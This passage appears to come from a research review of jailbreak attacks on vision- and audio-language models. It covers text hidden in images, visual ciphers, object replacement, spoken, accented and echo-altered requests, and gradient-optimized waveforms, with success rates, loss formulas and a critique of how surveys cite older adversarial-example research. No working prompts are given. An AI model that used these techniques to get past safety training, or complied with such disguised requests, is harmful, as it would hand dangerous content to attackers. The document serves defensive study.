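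Jain and colleagues separate the two most clearly, but they don't apply the distinction when they explain black-box attacks. They write that attackers without gradients rely on queries or transfer, but don't mention that transfer has worked much less well for jailbreaks. One of the two papers they cite on queries and transfer is by Papernot and colleagues, whose attack only had to make the model produce a wrong label.

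## Why do written words and ordinary pictures get past safety training?

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can write a harmful request in a picture, or use a photograph to supply the harmful part of an innocent-sounding question, instead of relying on transfer from another model. Both methods use the model's ordinary ability to read and recognize things, so anyone with a chatbot account can try them. Written words were already causing image models to make a different kind of mistake in 2021.

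### A label on an apple

The image encoder CLIP gained some ability to read from training on images paired with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found units inside CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms. According to OpenAI, one unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and the researchers used dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The technology site The Decoder reported that CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note with the word "iPod".

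OpenAI used the term "typographic attacks" for written words that make a model misidentify a picture. CLIP gave one label to the whole picture, so when a picture contained both a fruit and a written word, the word outweighed the fruit and the label was wrong.

In a jailbreak, the model reads the words correctly and then follows them. A model that understands pictures better should be harder to fool about the apple, but an attacker may also have an easier time giving it a harmful request.

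### The same words, typed and pictured

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) wrote 500 harmful questions on ten topics with GPT-4's help. They sent each question to six open models as typed text, then as words in a picture with a harmless typed instruction. They read the answers themselves and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts produced a forbidden answer. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for pictures.

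The effect depended heavily on the model. The rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6% on a MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2-Chat, but only from 83.4% to 85.2% on one built on an early version of Vicuna, which rarely refused typed questions anyway. CogVLM went from 8.2% to 87.0%, but this overstates the picture's effect on its refusals, because the model handled text without an image badly and most of its answers to typed questions were meaningless.

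FigStep changes the medium, but it also rewords the question and presents it as a writing task. Gong and colleagues tested these changes separately on 50 questions.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Original question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
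| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The medium matters, since moving the same words from text to a picture raised the attack success rate on all three models. But on two of them, a picture of the question worked less well than the typed question. Gong and colleagues think a direct question triggers refusals more easily than a writing task does, although some attempts may have failed because the models misunderstood.

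*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared written words with pictures. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question is paired with three images, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs: a generated picture of the question's key phrase, the phrase in writing, and both together. The typed question refers to the image instead of naming the harmful thing.

Five of the scenarios concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, and LLaVA-1.5 answered most of those questions without any attack. The average success rates therefore look quite different for the other eight:

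| Input | 7B model, all 13 | 7B model, other eight | 13B model, all 13 | 13B model, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question only | 41% | 11% | 45% | 16% |
| Generated picture | 45% | 16% | 45% | 16% |
| Written words | 72% | 55% | 72% | 56% |
| Picture and words | 72% | 56% | 73% | 57% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a relevant picture activates the connection between image and language, which developers had trained without safety data. With an irrelevant picture, they argue, the language model dominates and refuses. But a generated picture of a weapon had little effect, even though it is just as relevant as the weapon's name. The generated picture may have been harder for the model to interpret.

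### What happens on newer models

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated these older attacks on six newer models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They counted a request as a success if a panel of three language models judged that at least one of five answers fully complied.

FigStep still had a success rate of 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B, but no more than 11.3% on the other four models. The MM-SafetyBench comparison had reversed, and generated pictures now succeeded more often than written words on all six models, for example 48.7% against 33.3% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 10.8% against 5.7% on GPT-5.2. This agrees with the test of ten models by Li, Zhang and colleagues, in which every model refused written requests more often than harmful scenes. Developers may have dealt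 with the best-known weakness first, though neither study could examine the commercial models' training data.

Azulay and colleagues also designed four attacks in which neither the typed request nor any single visible element looks harmful:

- **Visual cipher:** the request appears in invented symbols, with a second image that gives their meanings.
- **Object replacement:** a harmless object takes the place of a harmful one in a realistic scene, which still implies the original.
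- **Text replacement:** a harmless word takes the place of a harmful one on something recognizable, such as a book cover.
- **Visual riddle:** the model has to solve picture analogies whose answers are the harmful concepts.

Each attack has a text-only version for comparison, and the two replacement attacks share one.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
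|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 10.7% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Cipher, visual | 40.9% | 97.5% | 14.5% | 8.2% | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| Replacement, text | 8.1% | 58.8% | 19.0% | 16.9% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| Object replacement | 4.1% | 52.0% | 45.6% | 11.5% | 35.6% | 41.1% |
| Text replacement in images | 12.9% | 32.8% | 48.6% | 14.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Riddle, text | 39.6% | 67.9% | – | 24.5% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
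| Riddle, visual | 13.8% | 52.2% | 6.3% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 38.4% |

The paper's abstract highlights the visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the text version. This is the table's largest gap in favour of images. Of the 23 possible comparisons, the visual version had the higher success rate in 11 and the text version in 12. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to images. The results support this for some models and attacks, but they don't show that image attacks generally work better than text attacks.

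Riddles account for five of the 12 comparisons in which text had the higher success rate. Models misunderstood visual riddles more often than written ones, so some of the visual riddles' low success rates reflect poor puzzle-solving and could rise as models improve. But better models aren't necessarily easier to jailbreak. The visual cipher succeeded 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and only 14.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

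Even plainer pictures can make a model comply with requests it otherwise wouldn't. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept a typed request the same and changed only the picture beside it. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with none of 50 requests without a picture, 40% when the picture showed one relevant object, 66% with several objects, and 76% with a complete scene. The paper attributes the effect to the scene as a whole, but the difference between several objects and a complete scene could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The evidence that relevant pictures increase compliance is much stronger.

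Wu and colleagues then tested nine models, including newer ones from OpenAI and Google, on 400 pairs of scenes and questions. They counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. The success rate was 34.5% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 58.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 31.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Rates varied widely by topic. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was 82% for malware and 3% for economic harm. FigStep, tested on a separate set of questions, had success rates of 21%, 38% and 33% on the same three models.

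Small details of an image can matter as much as its subject. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that most of their five models rarely complied with a harmful request sent alone or with an unrelated harmless image, but complied much more often when the image came from a published attack. Swapping images between requests, so that they no longer matched, lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 percentage points. On Gemma-3-4B, success rates differed by 19 points between images that differed only in padding and borders. Most attacks differ from each other in many ways, so comparing two of them gives little evidence about which difference matters.

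### Filtering the answer instead of the picture

In all these attacks, the answer is still ordinary text, however unusual the input. Azulay and colleagues therefore checked the answers with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a small model that detects harmful text. It flagged most of the harmful answers from the visual cipher attack and rarely flagged refusals.

Input filters did worse in tests by Wu and colleagues, who used an automated attack that spreads a request over several scenes and combines the answers. Llama Guard 3, a text filter, flagged only 3 of the typed questions in 50 attacks, and removing those questions lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 100% to 98%. ShieldGemma, an image filter, blocked 148 of 398 scenes. Neither filter checked the question and picture together, although the harm often came from the combination.

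Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter on a model's answers may miss content in a form that only the model can read if the filter is less capable than the model. Azulay and colleagues describe their filtering results as preliminary.

### Two explanations from text jailbreaks

*From LLMs to MLLMs* attributes multimodal jailbreaks to competing objectives, where an instruction outweighs the training to refuse, and mismatched generalization, where safety training doesn't cover something the model can do.

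Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests. To test competing objectives, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, and it complied with 22% of the requests. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. When they gave it rules against the usual wording of a refusal, it complied with 25%, and when they reversed those rules, it complied with none. The particular instruction therefore mattered, as the competing objectives explanation predicts.

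To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues used Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. The attack worked for 34% of the requests on GPT-4 but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64. GPT-4's ability to read it made that model more vulnerable. They concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

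A model can learn to read words in a picture, as it can learn to read Base64, without learning to refuse harmful requests written that way. *From LLMs to MLLMs* therefore classifies FigStep under mismatched generalization. But the experiment with the 50 questions suggests that competing objectives also play a part, because putting the original question in a picture rarely worked, while putting a writing task in a picture worked most of the time. The survey puts each attack in only one category, so it misses this combination.

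Both explanations are still hypotheses, even for text. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail.

### Does text-only safety training predict which attacks work?

If pictures got past safety training only because that training used text, a harmful request should succeed more often as a picture than as text. FigStep's results on the open models of 2023 fit this prediction, but newer results are almost evenly split.

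*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) shows that refusals learned from text can carry over to attacks that include images, contrary to the expectation that more safety training on text would do little against them. It applied unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain content, to text alone. On two versions of LLaVA, this kept the success rate of attacks that combined text and images below 8%, and it worked better than unlearning with images. The evidence is weaker than it looks if the typed part of an attack already gives the harm away, because a model could then refuse without understanding the image.

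A third prediction is that attaching any image should make a model less cautious. A blank image did have that effect on the early open models in MMJ-Bench, but it makes some newer models more cautious. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested harmless requests on sensitive topics and found that a blank image raised refusals from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals fell slightly, from 16% to 13%. Because the requests were harmless, the extra refusals don't show that the models resist real attacks.

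Text-only training therefore explains the early open models well but not current ones. Mismatched generalization explains current models better, because it only requires some gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. As developers train models on written requests in pictures, the gap moves to scenes, ciphers and implied objects, which roughly matches the 2026 results.

But this flexibility makes the explanation hard to test. Anyone can say after a successful attack that safety training must not have covered it. Predicting the success beforehand would require measuring what the training covered, and developers of commercial models rarely publish enough to do that. The explanation also doesn't account for why Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the written cipher but not the visual one, while Gemini 3 Flash resisted neither.

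### Is this a new kind of attack?

A picture of a written request is arguably a different kind of attack from a conventional adversarial example. Researchers studying adversarial examples mostly asked how far an attacker could change a model's output while barely changing the input. A picture of a written request has no original to stay close to, so a perturbation budget doesn't apply. The attacker also doesn't need gradients. Liu and colleagues stress that their method works without an adversarial attack on the text or the image, and Gong and colleagues contrast theirs with perturbation attacks for the same reason. When Gong and colleagues added strong random noise to their pictures, the words stayed readable, and the success rate fell only from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and stayed at 92% on LLaVA.

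The older classifiers also had no forbidden ability to unlock.

Attacks on classifiers weren't always invisible. OpenAI compared typographic attacks to the adversarial patch of 2017, a conspicuous printed pattern that makes a classifier misread whatever is near it. Goh and colleagues cite the patch work and the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. OpenAI did think that CLIP's ability to read had opened a new route of attack, but that was two years before FigStep.

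Mismatched generalization also has the same form as distribution shift, in which a model trained on one kind of input often does badly on another. By 2021, researchers were measuring distribution shift with collections such as ImageNet Sketch, which tests classifiers on drawings. A classifier that fails this test doesn't recognize the object, whereas a jailbroken model still reads the picture but doesn't refuse the request. The older research therefore explains why safety training on one kind of input may not carry over to another, but it didn't study models that keep one learned behaviour on the new input and lose another.

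These attacks are probably most closely related to text jailbreaks. The visual cipher has a text version that works about as well on several models, and Azulay and colleagues describe object replacement as the visual version of an attack on text models. A survey can explain these attacks without projected gradient descent, but it would be wrong to suggest that their history began with multimodal chatbots.

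## What do the surveys say about attacks through sound?

Attacks through sound are also older than multimodal chatbots. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers attacked voice assistants such as Siri and the speech recognizers inside them, which turn recordings into text. Most of the surveys cover sound only briefly, although some of these early attacks used nearly the same mathematics as later jailbreaks.

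### Commands that people cannot understand or hear

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, looked for sounds that a phone would act on but a person nearby wouldn't understand. In the black-box version, they stripped spoken commands of details that people rely on but speech recognizers mostly don't use. Two phones recognized 60% of the altered commands and 85% of the normal ones, while paid listeners understood 41% of the altered commands and 81% of the normal ones.

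The results varied a lot by command. Altering "OK Google" cut how often listeners understood it from 89% to 22%, without making it any harder for the phones to recognize. But listeners understood the altered "call 911" 94% of the time, slightly more often than the normal version.

The white-box version was much harder for people to understand. Listeners understood only one of 377 samples. The researchers used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer, to compute a command directly, which took 32 hours. Sphinx recognized the command in 82 of 100 tests through a loudspeaker.

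In *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the commands were inaudible. The attack carries a spoken command on ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, and relies on a flaw in microphones. A perfect microphone would produce a signal proportional to the incoming sound, but a real one adds a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2(t)$$

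Here s_in is the sound, s_out is the electrical signal, and A and B are constants. Squaring creates new frequencies, including the difference between any two in the original sound. Two ultrasonic tones 2 kHz apart therefore create a 2 kHz tone in the signal, which is in the audible range. The device filters out ultrasound only after this, so the command gets through.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models with seven speech systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Once someone had activated the assistant, all but one model accepted inaudible commands at distances from 4 cm to 1.75 m. The exception, an iPhone 6 Plus, still woke to an inaudible "Hey Siri".

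These assistants carried out any command they recognized, so there was no safety training to defeat. The attacker had to keep the owner from noticing. Both attacks are therefore more like prompt injection than a jailbreak.

### Making a recognizer write a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered ordinary recordings so that DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognizer, transcribed them as sentences the researchers had chosen. With white-box access, they searched for a quiet change δ to a recording x that would produce the target phrase t:

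$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 - c\,\log p(t \mid x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to producing the target phrase relative to keeping the change quiet. The limit τ caps the loudness of the change compared with the recording, and the researchers lowered it until the search failed. DeepSpeech estimates a character 50 times a second, and many sequences of characters, repeats and blanks reduce to the same phrase, so p(t | x+δ) adds up the probabilities of all of them. Apart from this sum, the loss is the same as the one later used to jailbreak vision-language models.

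They altered each of 100 recordings to transcribe as ten different wrong phrases, and the transcription matched the phrase exactly every time. On average, the peak of the change was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They could also make classical music transcribe as speech and speech transcribe as silence.

However, the changes stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and a little random noise removed the target phrase. An attacker who planned for the noise could get around it with a change about 10 decibels louder.

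The one-step fast gradient sign method could cause transcription errors but couldn't produce a chosen transcription. Carlini and Wagner took this as early evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples works less well for sound than for images.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the changes to the audio harder to hear by placing them where louder sounds mask them. The attack still produced every chosen sentence, and a listening study found that people effectively couldn't hear the changes. The researchers also made changes that still worked under simulated room acoustics.

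### Harmful requests read aloud

Audio-language models take in sound and text and answer in text. An attacker can read a harmful request aloud to the model, change how the request is spoken, or compute a change to the recording's waveform (the sequence of samples that makes it up). Only the third method closely resembles the attack on DeepSpeech.

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) converted 350 harmful questions from FigStep to speech. They compared the spoken questions with typed ones, asking for detailed steps in both cases, and counted a question as successful if any of five answers was harmful.

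| Model | Typed question | Spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 69% for spoken questions on the four open models. Speech made a large difference only on the two Qwen models. The SALMONN models are built on language models without proper safety training and answered most of the typed questions too, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of sound.

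The typed request for steps seems to matter. Qwen2-Audio answered 25.4% of the questions when they were given as audio without typed text, not much more than the 21.0% it answered when they were typed on their own. FigStep showed a similar pattern with images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly all the plain questions, so Yang and colleagues split each of 50 other requests between audio and text. The recording supplied one harmful word, and the text supplied the rest of the question along with jailbreak instructions. This succeeded for 62.7% of the requests when the word was read aloud normally and 70.7% when it was disguised. The rate was 27.3% when the disguised word was in the text instead. Speech therefore helped against this model, but only as part of a jailbreak that split the request. *ARENA* (2026) automates the search for attacks that pair harmless text with harmful audio.

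Even a recording without speech can affect whether a model refuses. Adding noise or silence to typed harmful questions changed the attack success rate against Qwen-Audio by up to 33 percentage points. Similarly, adding a blank image made some early vision-language models less likely to refuse.

### Changing the voice, accent or language

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) translated 520 harmful requests from English into five other languages and sent them to five open models as text and as speech. They chose models that usually refused spoken requests.

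Across all six languages, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time through speech and 3.9% through text. The abstract's figure, that speech was 3.1 times as successful as text, is for German alone, where the success rate was 12.3% for speech and 3.9% for text. In English, speech did slightly worse than text, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

Accents made a difference mainly when they were artificial. Attacks spoken in English by voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian, succeeded 2.5% of the time on average. When a speech program used a voice built for another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read English, the average was 11.4%. The higher rate may come from the odd sound of those voices, so it is weak evidence that models refuse people with foreign accents less often.

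Echoes had a much larger effect. One kind of reverberation raised the average across the six languages from 6.2% to 33.6%. But Roh and colleagues counted every answer that an automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled unsafe, even if it didn't address the request. Heavy reverberation makes speech harder to understand, so some of these answers may have been unsafe but not useful to an attacker.

They call the echoes "adversarial perturbations", although nobody computed them against a model and anyone could add them with ordinary audio software. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) also studied simple changes to sounds and images, using 1,900 prompts on seven frontier models.

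*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey with original tests, so several of these attacks can be compared under the same conditions. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests on ten open models. The two defences they tested were VoiceShield, a filter that checks the recording, and a prompt telling the model to be careful.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
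|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text-style jailbreak, spoken | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 kinds of sound processing | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |

The attack that varied voices and languages had the highest success rate, but it had 20 versions and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the first four attacks had one version each. The attack that varied sound processing also had 20 versions and had half the success rate, so the number of attempts can't fully explain the difference.

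Feng and colleagues describe the voice attack as acoustic, meaning it changes how a request is spoken. But only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages. The result could be due as much to weaker safety training in those languages as to the voice. Testing the same translations as text would have helped separate the two effects.

The attack also took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for role-play. The models refused 17% of harmless requests without a defence, but 31% with VoiceShield and 46% with the defensive prompt.

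Several benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 test attacks through sound in two ways. According to Feng and colleagues, JALMBench and AJailBench convert known text jailbreaks into speech, while Jailbreak-AudioBench varies properties such as accent and emotion. AJailBench also varies some of these properties. A model's score on spoken text jailbreaks mostly measures whether its refusals carry over from text to speech, and is little evidence of how it handles a computed waveform.

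### Optimized waveforms

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) used projected gradient descent to jailbreak four audio-language models they had trained. Fifteen people recorded 180 harmful questions, and the attack altered each recording to make the model begin with an agreeable reply. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it was unsafe and relevant to the question.

The attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally handled safely. Random noise succeeded on at most 7%. The computed changes were 62 to 68 decibels quieter than the speech, so their typical amplitude was less than a thousandth of the speech's.

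This is far quieter than the changes that fooled DeepSpeech. The two papers measure loudness differently, but the difference is probably too small to explain the gap. The jailbreak may be an easier task, because the recording already contains the harmful question and the attacker only has to change how the model starts its answer. In the DeepSpeech attack, the attacker had to change the whole transcribed sentence.

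Peri and colleagues concluded that methods for hiding changes behind louder sounds, which researchers had developed for speech recognizers, weren't necessary here.

The changes transferred poorly to other models, as with optimized images. Between the researchers' own models, which had similar training, they worked about 10% of the time. On SpeechGPT, a model from another group, changes made on two of the researchers' models succeeded 6% and 10% of the time, while random noise succeeded on 20% to 22% of the recordings. The SpeechGPT result is therefore no evidence that the computed changes helped, though the paper describes transfer as reasonably successful. A change made for one question also did no better than noise when applied to another.

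Adding faint random noise to the recording before the model processed it cut the success rate from above 90% to between 3% and 8%. An attacker who knew about the noise could still succeed, though less often and with a more audible change. Carlini and Wagner had found nearly the same thing with DeepSpeech six years earlier.

Later attacks have gone beyond changing one recording for one model. Feng and colleagues describe reusable sound clips, changes designed to survive being played aloud, and an attack that uses only the encoder. Their experiments don't include optimized waveforms, so the table above doesn't show how these attacks compare with role-play or a change of voice.

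### How well the surveys cover sound

The general surveys cover little work on sound. Apart from DolphinAttack and the attack on DeepSpeech, Jain and colleagues list only seven works on audio, and Xuannan Liu and colleagues list two.

Jiang and colleagues discuss audio and speech separately, but one of the figures in their audio section can't be evidence about sound. They cite a success rate above 90% "in LLaVA" for an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023). LLaVA takes images and text, not audio. The 2023 paper deals with both images and sounds, which may explain the confusion. The figure may not measure jailbreaking either, since Peri and colleagues describe the paper as a study of prompt injection, which they distinguish from jailbreaks by adversarial perturbation.

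The survey by Feng and colleagues is much more useful for sound. It sorts attacks by whether they change the words, the way of speaking, the signal or the model's internal vectors. Within the signal group, it separates computed changes from ordinary processing such as echoes, while the paper by Roh and colleagues uses "adversarial perturbation" for both. The survey by Feng and colleagues is weakest on language, because it counts translation as a change in the way of speaking.

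Jain and colleagues cover video even less than sound, although a review by Wen and colleagues covers audio-visual attacks. A video usually has both sound and pictures, so an attacker may be able to use either. Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied sound-only attacks on models that combine three types of input, but such models have no obvious place in a survey organized by input type.

Reviews from before the first multimodal jailbreaks covered the older speech attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) has a section on the DeepSpeech attack. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes DolphinAttack and a defence against it called EarArray. Because ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, EarArray could detect inaudible commands, and it did so with 99% accuracy.

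Among the newer surveys, Jain and colleagues cite both of these attacks. Feng and colleagues say that early waveform jailbreaks adapted gradient methods from speech recognition, but they cite no speech attack from before 2023, so readers don't learn who developed those methods.

The omission matters most for optimized waveforms, where the objective, the use of gradients and the weakness to random noise were all known by 2018. It matters less for spoken requests and changes of accent, which depend on how far refusals learned from text carry over to speech. DolphinAttack and the hidden voice commands are mainly relevant to assistants that can act on their owners' behalf, because someone nearby might give them a command unnoticed.

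Research on speech recognizers is also still directly useful because audio-language models reuse their parts. The five models that Roh and colleagues chose all build on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. In 2024, Raina and Gales found short sounds that could control Whisper. According to Feng and colleagues, other researchers have since extended the idea to audio-language models.

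## Do the surveys connect these attacks to earlier robustness research?

Three of the surveys (*From LLMs to MLLMs*, Xuannan Liu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues) cite none of seven well-known papers on attacks against image and speech models. Jain and colleagues cite five of the seven, and Daizong Liu and colleagues also credit several older methods.

A citation is only weak evidence that a survey uses earlier work. A survey may list an old paper without using it, or include an old formula without crediting anyone. Readers gain more when a survey uses an old result to explain why an attack works or to predict when it will fail. Jain and colleagues do some of this, though not always correctly.

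### A check of the reference lists

Each of the seven papers introduced a method or result relevant to multimodal jailbreaks. The table shows which of them appear in the complete reference lists of four surveys, along with the date of each survey version compared.

| Earlier paper | Contribution | *From LLMs to MLLMs*, June 2024 | Xuannan Liu and colleagues, December 2024 | Jiang and colleagues, March 2025 | Jain and colleagues, 2026 |
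|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Discovery of adversarial examples | No | No | No | Yes, under the wrong author |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Linear explanation, one-step attack | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Projected gradient descent as the standard test | No | No | No | Yes |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Attacks through a surrogate model | No | No | No | Yes |
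| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | Ways around blocked gradients | No | No | No | No |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | Chosen transcriptions from altered speech | No | No | No | Yes |
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | Typographic attacks on CLIP | No | No | No | No |

A different choice of seven papers would hardly change the result for the first three surveys. Only nine of the 61 references in the survey by Jiang and colleagues date from before 2023, and all nine are for datasets, although the survey's title describes it as a review of "adversarial robustness".

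*From LLMs to MLLMs* cites six works from before 2023, none of them about attacks on image or speech models. It supports its statement that language models have become targets of adversarial attacks by citing a hate-speech dataset, a test of truthfulness, OpenAI's paper on training with human feedback, and a 2024 survey of language-model security. The paper seems to use "adversarial attack" much more loosely than the research on classifiers does.

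The reference list by Xuannan Liu and colleagues is far longer, with 176 entries. Its oldest paper on an attack is from 2022 and concerns the safety filter of an image generator. The list includes older sources on other subjects, such as a 2008 textbook on genetic algorithms, which one of the attacks uses to search for prompts. But it has no source from before 2022 for the gradient methods that many more of the attacks use.

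Jain and colleagues cite eleven older works on attacking or defending image and speech models, and five more on poisoned training data. They list Ian Goodfellow as the only author of the 2013 paper, though it had others. A search of their references for Szegedy's name would find only the 2014 paper, which he co-wrote.

A survey by Daizong Liu and colleagues already covered earlier robustness research in July 2024. It lists the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack on image classifiers as tools for white-box attacks. It also describes older ways of attacking a model through queries alone.

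The table covers only four of the eleven surveys, so it can't show how common the omission is. The June 2024 version of *From LLMs to MLLMs* is a preprint that came out before the survey was published at a conference, and the published version may differ. Not every "No" is a fault. The paper by Goh and colleagues matters mainly for attacks that use written words in images, and a survey could explain those attacks well without citing it.

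### Old formulas without their history

Xuannan Liu and colleagues credit only recent attack papers for their formulas for attacks on the encoder and on the whole model. But Carlini and Wagner used nearly the same whole-model loss to attack a speech recognizer in 2018.

A third formula in the same survey is for attackers who can't compute gradients. They can estimate the slope of the loss L by changing the input x slightly in both directions and comparing the model's outputs:

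$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{L\big(M(x+\delta)\big) - L\big(M(x-\delta)\big)}{2\delta}$$

M is the model and δ is the small change. Suppose x is a single pixel value and δ is 0.01. If the loss is 2.30 with the brighter pixel and 2.26 with the darker one, the estimated slope is 0.04 divided by 0.02, or 2. The attacker would darken that pixel to lower the loss.

This takes two queries per pixel value, so a full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image would take 301,056 queries. Attackers therefore need methods that use fewer queries. Zer0-Jack, a 2024 jailbreak described by Xuannan Liu and colleagues, adjusts only some regions of the image. The older random gradient-free method, described by Daizong Liu and colleagues, samples random directions to estimate the gradient.

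The two surveys give different impressions of how new query-based attacks are. Xuannan Liu and colleagues illustrate the formula with Zer0-Jack and another attack from 2024. Jain and colleagues credit query-based attacks to a 2018 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "limited queries and information".

None of the four lists includes the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Xuannan Liu and colleagues present the small network used to attack Chameleon as that attack's own contribution. Here too, readers don't learn that researchers had been getting around blocked gradients this way for six years.

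Jiang and colleagues also print older formulas without a source, and there the lack of a source may have done some harm. For attacks that alter both the image x and the typed prompt t, they give

$$\max_{\delta_x,\,\delta_t} \; L\big(M(x+\delta_x,\ t+\delta_t),\ t_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The formula by Jiang and colleagues maximizes L, but they don't define L. The formula would be right if L measured how well the answer matched the target text. But if L is a loss, as in the research on classifiers, maximizing it pushes the answer away from the target. Jain and colleagues minimize the loss when the attacker wants a particular output.

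Their limit on the typed prompt is also odd because it caps changes to the text in the same way as changes to the image, even though you can't add a small number to a word. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying that changing text means replacing tokens or altering the tokens' vectors.

Jiang and colleagues also define an adversarial attack as one that makes the model's output differ from the original output. This works for a classifier, which has a fixed list of labels, but a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so a harmless rephrasing would meet the definition.

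Daizong Liu and colleagues also seem to have made a mistake. Their formula for attacks without a chosen target puts the minus sign in front of the minimization instead of the loss, so, read literally, it finds the change that best preserves the original answer. Readers could at least correct the formula by looking up the papers they credit for the methods.

Jain and colleagues are the most careful about sources. They take the limit on each change from Mądry and colleagues, the untargeted attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, and the targeted attack from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples in the physical world, but they give no source for their jailbreak formula.

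### Where the surveys say the attacks come from

Xuannan Liu and colleagues trace jailbreak research to "the field of LLMs" and say it expanded once models could take images. That order is right for typed jailbreaks, which users were sharing before the first papers on optimized images. But the survey's first example of a text jailbreak is the computed suffix that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. Qi's and Carlini's groups had published their optimized images a month earlier, so those images can't have been based on the suffix attack.

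*From LLMs to MLLMs* compares multimodal jailbreaks with "unimodal" ones, meaning jailbreaks of text-only language models. The comparison doesn't include image classifiers, although they are also unimodal.

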